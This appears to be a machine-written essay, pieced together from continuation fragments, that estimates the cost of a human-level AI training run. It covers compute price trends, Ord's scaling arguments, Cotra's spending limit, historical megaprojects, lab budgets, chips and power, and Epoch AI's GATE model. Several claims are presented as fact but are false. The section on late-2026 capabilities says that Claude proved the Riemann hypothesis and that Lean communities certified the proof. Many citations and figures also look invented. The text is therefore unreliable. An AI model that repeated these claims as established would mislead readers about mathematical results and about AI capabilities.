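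Competition makes it hard for AI companies to stop developing stronger models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls 5- to 10-fold a year. A company that kept selling last year's abilities would have to cut its prices by 80–90% or lose customers to competitors that did. A stronger model can sell for more for a while, so companies put the money they save on old abilities into developing new ones.

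The cost of training the best model can therefore rise for years while the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls. Extending the trend in the best model's cost forecasts how much developers will choose to spend. An estimate of the cost of human-level AI should instead start from the compute it would require and apply the trend in the cost of a fixed ability.

### Ord's argument that further gains cost disproportionately more

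Falling costs would help less if each step in ability took far more compute than the last, which is the theme of a series of essays by the philosopher Toby Ord. The scaling laws for the main stage of training support this idea. With the exponent of 0.154 that Epoch AI used in its Direct Approach, halving the excess loss takes about 90 times as much compute.

Labs have recently got much of their progress from reinforcement learning instead. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, so a lab can improve its models without lowering their loss.

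But reinforcement learning may take a lot of compute for the amount a model learns. In pretraining, the model gets a correction for every token. If the only feedback is whether an attempt passed or failed, the model gets at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt was. A task that takes 100,000 tokens then uses ten times as much compute for each pass-or-fail result as one that takes 10,000. This is the same problem as Cotra's effective horizon, and it would raise F as labs train on longer tasks. Partial credit and step-by-step checking reduce the problem.

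This cost is easy to miss while reinforcement learning takes only a small part of the training budget, because a lab can then increase it tenfold without spending much more in total. Once it takes half the budget, that is no longer possible. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warned that progress might slow at that point. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for the same reason.

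The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons still double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. The forecast covers another year, and labs publish too little about their training budgets to show how much further those budgets could grow.

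Ord's other argument concerns the cost of using the models. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises his case that reinforcement learning improves models largely by making them think longer, and the developer pays for that thinking at every use but for training only once. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* observes that METR's graphs show how long a task AI can do, but not what the work costs. Over seven years, models grew about 4,000-fold in size, and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. If the length of the tasks and the cost of doing them both triple each year, AI stays equally expensive relative to a human worker. If the cost grows faster, AI could become capable of long tasks but too expensive to use for them. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising.

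*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, reaches the opposite conclusion from METR's data. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. For tasks at this length, the cost of AI relative to human labour has not risen across successive leading models. Among the tasks that models complete, longer ones aren't relatively more expensive either. If AI spending is capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons still double about every three months. This is fairly strong evidence against rising relative costs on METR's tasks, though those are mostly software tasks and software workers are expensive.

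Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied to Ord that the cost of using a model at a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, so an agent that is too expensive at first may soon become affordable. A reader in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* suggested that the value of the work might rise exponentially along with its cost. Anthropic's compute bill has fallen steeply relative to its revenue, which fits that view so far.

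These replies concern whether each step is worth its price, and none of them refutes the claim that each step takes more compute than the last. For the training requirement, Ord's argument is a reason to doubt that tenfold savings extend to abilities that models learn only from long tasks.

### What the models of late 2026 can do, and what they cost

The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. The exact horizon is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than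 10%.

AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The communities behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (Huiberts, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes. That result also passed Lean's checks.

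The developers haven't said what it cost to train these models, but company accounts give an upper limit. Anthropic spent about $29 billion on compute from the start of 2023 to the end of September 2026, equal to 0.023% of one year's world output. That includes all its experiments, training runs and computing for customers. Spending at the third-quarter pace through November would raise the total to roughly 0.03%. A single model's final run must have cost far less. If it cost between $500 million and $3 billion, that was 0.0004% to 0.002% of a year's world output.

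At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, $29 billion buys 2.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is equivalent to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms if methods improved threefold a year, or 3 × 10³⁴ if they improved tenfold a year. Estimates of the compute required for anything Claude can already do are too high if they exceed those levels.

This counts most against the evolution anchor and the anchor with horizons of months to years. People usually need months or years to make progress on a famous conjecture. If a model needed equally long training lessons to do the same, its training would have cost 78% of a year's world output even with tenfold algorithmic progress. That is over 3,000 times everything Anthropic had spent on compute. The evolution anchor is too high by a further factor of a thousand. Davidson's 10³⁶ also looks too high for this kind of work, by a factor of more than 30 at the fastest rate and tens of thousands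 at the middle rate.

Mathematics, however, is an unusually favourable case. A proof checker can confirm each step immediately, so a model can learn from short exercises and combine the skills later. Alpöge also guided Claude's approach for much of the work. Running a company or choosing a research programme gives slower and vaguer feedback, and Cotra introduced the long horizons for skills like these.

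The newest tests show weaknesses in AI models. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In a November report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons predicted from benchmarks with data on work inside the labs. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as those Google measured.

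Nobody knows how much more training would produce these missing abilities. They may come from better practice tasks at little extra cost, or they may require slow real-world experience that cheap computation can't replace. At today's prices, a human-level run that cost 1% of world output would use about 2,600 times as many FLOP as Grok 4's, a bigger increase than the roughly 1,600-fold one from GPT-3 to Grok 4. If the requirement is that high, then after 2.8 years at the fast rates, or 7.9 years at the slow ones, the same run would cost no more than Grok 4's did.

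## How much money, hardware and power could go into training

If human-level AI required a training run costing 1% of world output, the run would happen only if someone could raise $1.28 trillion, expected the result to be worth it, and could buy enough chips and electricity. Otherwise, developers would have to wait until better methods and cheaper chips lowered the cost.

### Cotra's limit on spending

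Cotra's 2020 forecast includes an estimate of the most that anyone would pay for one final training run. It starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, which takes it to about $180 billion in 2040. She thought companies could afford such sums because the AI companies each had around $100 billion in cash and could borrow several hundred billion more. The estimate stops doubling when it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra derived that limit as follows:

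1. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon programme suggest that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years.
2. Transformative AI would probably be worth more than either, so a government might spend 1% a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total.
3. If the whole project costs five times as much as the final run, the run itself can cost 1% of GDP.

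US GDP is about $32 trillion, so the limit is currently around $320 billion, or 0.25% of world output. On Cotra's assumptions, therefore, no single country would pay for a run that cost 1% of world output. If the whole project costs ten times as much as the final run, as OpenAI's 2024 accounts suggest, the limit for the run falls to $160 billion.

Cotra's growth rate for spending now looks too slow. Astral Codex Ten reports that a later analysis found both Cotra and Davidson had underestimated the growth of effective compute, one component of which is willingness to spend. The largest training run would pass Cotra's spending limit between about 2031 and 2033 on the published cost trends, compared with the early 2040s at her growth rate.

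### What earlier megaprojects cost

The two American precedents were smaller than Cotra assumed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* found that each took 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year. It puts their peak shares of federal spending at 1% for the Manhattan Project and 2.2% for Apollo. Carey used the 1% figure as a share of GDP, and Lohn and Musser used the 2.2% figure the same way, so they probably confused the two measures.

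*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts spending at the peak of the Apollo years at 0.8% of GDP, but that figure covers all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service's budget figures imply that NASA's total was about 0.6%. If a government would spend only 0.4% of GDP a year for four years, and a fifth of the money went to the final training run, the run could cost about $100 billion, or 0.08% of world output.

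British history has much larger examples. In Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, the figures for railway building and for the war against Napoleon both far exceed Cotra's limit:

| Spending | Who paid | Peak year | Share of national GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US government | 1946 | 0.4% |
| Apollo programme | US government | 1966 | 0.4% |
| British railways | Private investors | 1847 | 7.3% |
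| All British government spending in wartime | Taxpayers and lenders | 1814 | about 36% |

During Britain's railway boom, investment in railways averaged 5.6% of GDP from 1846 to 1849, and in 1847 it made up half of all investment in the country. Nearly all the money came from individuals who hoped for profits of around 10% a year. If Americans put the same share of their GDP into AI as the British put into railways in 1847, they would spend 1.8% of world output in a year.

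But that money paid for many separate lines, each of which could earn fares as soon as it opened. A single large project is a better comparison for one training run. The London and Birmingham Railway cost about 1% of a year's British GDP, spread over five years of construction, and the Panama Canal cost almost exactly 1% of US GDP in the year it opened. These are precedents for Cotra's limit of 1% for a single run, although they are not the projects she used.

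The railways also show that investors can lose money. Between 1845 and 1848 the network more than doubled in length, while revenue per mile fell by 27%. Charlotte Brontë held shares in one company that had risen from £50 to £120 but were worth only £20 by the end of 1849. Most lines stayed in service, and Odlyzko thinks the country as a whole quite likely gained.

If AI investment crashed, the hardware left behind would stay useful for less time than railways do. The investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), points out that data centres need their hardware replaced often, while railways can last a century. The buyer of a chip that loses 28% of its value in a year has to recover the purchase price quickly.

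Spending could exceed Cotra's limit for several other reasons. A government that feared losing a war might spend far more than 1% of GDP, as Britain did in 1814. It could also force chip makers to sell at close to cost, so that the same money bought more compute. And a project can exceed its budget once it is under way. The Manhattan Project was first estimated at $148 million and ended up costing $2.2 billion. Congressional leaders had in effect given the War Department unlimited funds without knowing what the project was.

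### From the industry's total down to one run

The AI industry's total spending is already on the scale of the threshold. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year, or 0.8% of world output and 3% of US GDP. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud and internet businesses. They spent $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that they will spend $770 billion over the whole year and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

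A single lab gets only part of this. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. The rest served smaller developers, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and many other uses. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI's compute in 2025 went in roughly equal parts to research and to serving customers. If final runs take about a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the total shrinks quickly:

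| | Share of the line above | Amount per year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI capital expenditure | – | $1,000bn | 0.8% |
| The largest lab | 12.5% | $125bn | 0.1% |
| Its research compute | 50% | $63bn | 0.05% |
| Its final training runs | 10% | $6bn | 0.005% |

This estimate assumes that labs will divide new equipment the same way as old. It also counts money for chips and buildings that will not be working until later. Dividing OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 the same way gives a lower figure, $2.5 billion.

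A run costing 1% of world output would therefore cost 200 to 500 times as much as all of the largest lab's final runs in a year. Even if a lab spent the industry's entire 2026 capital expenditure on one run, the hardware would cost less than $1.28 trillion.

But the labs' share is growing. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total AI compute tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute. If theirs kept quadrupling each year while the total kept tripling, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the whole industry's.

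To keep compute growing fourfold a year from then on, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, even with cheaper chips. If annual spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or about 5% of world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. If capital expenditure stopped growing, the stock of compute would still increase for years, because companies would add chips faster than old ones wore out.

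### Commitments and borrowing

The labs' plans extend these trends. OpenAI expects to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to a July presentation described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In February the company told investors its target was around $600 billion, although that figure may not have included the same kinds of infrastructure.

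OpenAI's plan averages $171 billion a year, or 0.13% of world output. If spending starts at $50 billion in 2026 and grows at a constant rate, it has to rise by about 65% a year and reach $366 billion in 2030, which is more than the $350 billion in revenue OpenAI projects for that year. The compute would serve customers as well as research. If half of it went to research and a tenth of that half went to final training runs, all of OpenAI's final runs over the five years would cost $43 billion.

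Nolan reported that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in its November filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate of spending on compute, Anthropic would take nearly 23 years to spend that much, so it evidently expects to spend much more each year. The commitments equal 0.07% of world output a year if spread over ten years, or 0.14% if spread over five.

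Commitments differ from plans because a company may have to pay even if its revenue is lower than expected. OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, down from the $305 billion it projected in May. Stan explains that OpenAI's spending can rise while this shortfall shrinks because partners finance much of the construction. Those partners then carry part of the risk.

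They have less room to do so than they used to. Capital expenditure now takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, and they increasingly borrow to pay for it. In *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank warned that AI borrowing was adding to the risks in the global financial system. It described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it easier for trouble at one company to spread to others. (In a circular deal, for example, a chip maker invests in a developer that spends the money on its chips.)

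Borrowing $1.28 trillion for one training run would require more than four times the cloud companies' bond sales for 2026. The sum is also larger than the $965 billion valuation investors gave Anthropic in May. A company would probably need government backing to raise that much for a run that might fail.

### Whether the run could pay for itself

The possible revenue is large enough to justify a $1.28 trillion training run. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If investors wanted a 10% return, the run would have to earn $128 billion a year after running costs, or about 0.3% of what the world pays for labour. If it had only a one-in-four chance of success, it would have to earn four times as much when it succeeded, which is still only around 1%.

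This assumes the profits last. Since January 2026, the best models anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. If competitors caught up with a human-level model just as fast, the developer would have to earn back $1.28 trillion in four months. That would take profits at a rate of $3.8 trillion a year, nearly 8% of all labour income.

Competitors might need much longer to match a trillion-dollar run, because few of them could get the chips. But distillation would give them a cheaper way to catch up, and the first developer would have shown them that the method worked. A private funder therefore has to consider both whether the run will succeed and how long its lead would last. A government would worry less about profit. The United States funded the Manhattan and Apollo projects, although neither earned any.

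Investors' current spending on AI implies that they expect large gains. Wachter estimates future growth from this investment by assuming that the last dollar invested just breaks even, which implies that productivity will soon rise by a factor of about 2.7. If investors are wrong, as the railway investors were, their spending is a poor guide to what AI will do, and funding could fall long before any training run costs 1% of world output.

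### Chips, power and building time

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. With 500,000 B200 chips running at 40% of their top speed, it would do 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. How much hardware a $1.28 trillion run needs depends on whether that price covers only the use of the chips or the purchase of the whole site:

| | Price covers use for 100 days | Price covers the purchase |
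|---|---|---|
| Size of the run | 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power | 330 gigawatts | 34 gigawatts |
| Purchase price of the sites | $12.5 trillion | $1.28 trillion |
| Purchase price as a share of world output | 10% | 1% |

For a developer to pay 1% of world output for the use of chips in a 100-day run, somebody would first have to spend about 10% of world output building the sites. A year-long run would need only 90 gigawatts, at a purchase price of $3.4 trillion, but the developer would have to wait a year to learn whether it had worked.

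No single developer has either amount of hardware in the table. The smaller cluster is equivalent to 38 million H100s and the larger one to about 370 million. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with a total computing power of about 20 million H100s, and OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts.

If the world's stock kept tripling each year, it would reach 370 million in the second half of 2028. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 and based on bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, projects growth of 2.25-fold a year, which would delay that point to the middle of 2029. At either date, the developer would need every AI chip in the world. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the combined computing power of newly sold chips was rising 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

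Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run a US national project could carry out by the end of 2027. They assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware and chips improving by 30% a year. A 100-day run on all that hardware, using 8-bit numbers, would take 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A second estimate, based on the growth of Nvidia's sales, gives 3 × 10²⁹, and they settled on 2 × 10²⁹, about 400 times as much as Grok 4's training run. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, using the chips for such a run would cost $200 billion, or 0.16% of world output, which is well short of 1% even though the project would be larger than Apollo.

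They estimate that the project would need 27 million H100-equivalents and 7.4 gigawatts of power, somewhat more than the average demand of New York City. The power estimate is probably too low. It multiplies the chips' rated power by their 40% utilisation, but a chip doing 40% of its maximum work still draws much more than 40% of its maximum power. At the 75% that Cottier and colleagues used, the cluster would need about 14 gigawatts. Data from OpenAI's data centres support a similar figure. They used 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, so after two years of 40% annual efficiency improvements, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 15 gigawatts.

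The difference matters because Berg and Ho planned to power the cluster with 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants due in 2027. If the cluster needed 14 gigawatts, the government would also have to take power from existing plants, which Berg and Ho note it could do under a US law, the Defense Production Act.

Power plants also take longer to build than computing sites. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months, whereas plants of more than three gigawatts have historically taken about five years. A government could shorten that time by having suppliers fill its orders first. It would have less control over how long researchers need to prepare a run hundreds of times larger than any before it, because they have to test their methods at each intermediate scale.

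### Why a very large order would buy less compute

The estimates so far assume that the price of compute doesn't change with the size of the order, and Berg and Ho also leave out price effects. But chip factories run close to capacity and new ones take years to build, so a sudden order worth several percent of world output would mostly bid up the price of chips that existing factories could already make.

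Suppose a 1% higher price leads manufacturers to supply e% more hardware. The number e is called the elasticity of supply. If total spending on hardware rises by a factor of S, then:

quantity rises by S^(e/(1+e)), and price rises by S^(1/(1+e))

The two factors multiply to S, as they must. If one buyer's order raised the world's spending on AI hardware from $1 trillion to $10 trillion in a year, the result would be:

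| Elasticity of supply | Hardware produced | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 2.2 | × 4.6 |
| 1 | × 3.2 | × 3.2 |
| 3 | × 5.6 | × 1.8 |
| No limit on supply | × 10 | unchanged |

Chip supply responds little to higher prices at first and more as manufacturers add factories, so a buyer who spread the same spending over five years would get far more chips. Using the chips also requires memory, networking equipment, transformers and electricians, and a shortage of any one can delay the rest.

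Much smaller increases in demand have already raised prices. The hourly cost of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI. In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the rise cancelled about a year of progress. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for one data centre and part of another. That is twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025, and it may include a large premium.

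A training run also competes with paying customers for chips. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. Whoever paid for a huge run would have to outbid everyone who wanted those chips for other work.

Higher prices both strengthen and weaken the case that training could take a large share of world output. They raise the cost of any given run. If prices doubled, a run of 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost 1% of world output, whereas at today's prices a run would have to be twice that size to cost as much. But higher prices also give a developer more reason to wait, since a run postponed by two years would cost less and might not need a rush order.

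### The case for far larger investment

The limits above assume an economy that grows at its normal rate. If AI could do most human work, output would grow much faster, and spending a large share of it on AI might be sensible. Epoch AI built a model to study this possibility, called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), and described it in *GATE* (2025). The model has three linked parts:

1. Investment pays for chips, chip factories and data centres, and for research into better hardware and algorithms. Together these determine how much effective compute the world has.
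2. Some of the compute trains AI. As training compute grows, AI can do a larger share of all work tasks. The rest of the compute runs AI systems that act as "digital workers" on those tasks.
3. Digital workers, people, ordinary capital and fixed resources such as land produce the world's output. People consume part of it, and the rest pays for more investment.

An imaginary "social planner" chooses how much to invest to maximize a typical household's consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. Users can set the speed of progress in hardware and algorithms, the amount of compute full automation requires, and how badly the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest. The default for that last setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, the value Tadepalli borrowed. The model also includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand computing or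 other capital quickly.

With the default settings, the planner invests an enormous amount from the first year:

| | AI investment as a share of world output |
|---|---|
| Default settings, March 2025 | 20% |
| Default settings, June 2025 | 24%, or $25 trillion |
| With spillovers and investor uncertainty added | 15% |
| Actual AI capital expenditure, 2026 | 0.8% |

The planner spends this much because full automation would be so valuable. If an extra $25 trillion brought it forward by one year, AI could do work that year that now earns people $50 trillion. Potlogea and Ho also found that growth speeds up well before full automation. In the default simulation, the world economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year once it can do 50–70%.

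They then added several obstacles. One was that a developer captures only part of the benefit of its research, because others learn from it. This barely changed investment in the first year. Adding uncertainty, with a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, reduced that investment to 15%. When they also assumed that workers who lost their tasks to AI could not move to others, growth still reached 12% a year by the time AI could do 40% of tasks.

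GATE's investment figure covers all AI spending worldwide, including chips for running models after training. If one developer controlled all of the default 24% of world output, used half its compute for research and a tenth of that half for final runs, those runs would cost 1.2% of world output. So a run near the 1% threshold is plausible in GATE's scenario, but only if total investment is about thirty times as high as today's and one developer controls nearly all of it. If several labs were competing, each run would cost less.

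The strongest reason for doubt is the gap between GATE's investment figure and the real one. When Epoch AI announced the model in *GATE* (2025), it called the 20% figure unrealistic and advised readers to use the results as a guide to how the economy might behave, not as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and the hosts of the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reacted to it with disbelief. The IMF's estimate of 3.1% real growth for 2026 shows no such acceleration.

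Potlogea and Ho could not say which missing factor explains most of the gap. They mention possible regulation and taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and investors' dislike of unfamiliar risks. They still take the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

GATE's use of a planner may explain part of it. The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, notes that GATE is not meant to represent how a market would invest. A planner counts everyone's gains, while a company counts only its own profits and can lose them to competitors within months. Golub adds that AI research creates harms for others, such as the danger of people losing control of weapons, and that neither investors nor GATE's planner takes these into account. If they were included, less investment might be better for society.

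Golub's main technical criticism is that GATE uses a single fixed number to describe how people and AI work together. AI that starts by doing routine tasks for experts may later manage or replace them, and this change could alter many of the model's results. He also calls several of the model's cost assumptions controversial, including the adjustment costs, which determine how quickly the world can turn money into chips.

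GATE also assumes that enough compute will eventually automate any task, and that software can replace people everywhere without robots or other new equipment. It ignores the time businesses need to adopt new technology. These simplifications make investment look more attractive than it is. On the other hand, the model leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and the possibility that AI could improve its own algorithms very quickly without more chips. Such rapid self-improvement would raise growth, but it would also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and so the cost of a training run.

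Faster growth would also raise the threshold. At 23% a year, world output would double in less than three and a half years, and a training run would then have to cost about $2.6 trillion to equal 1% of it.
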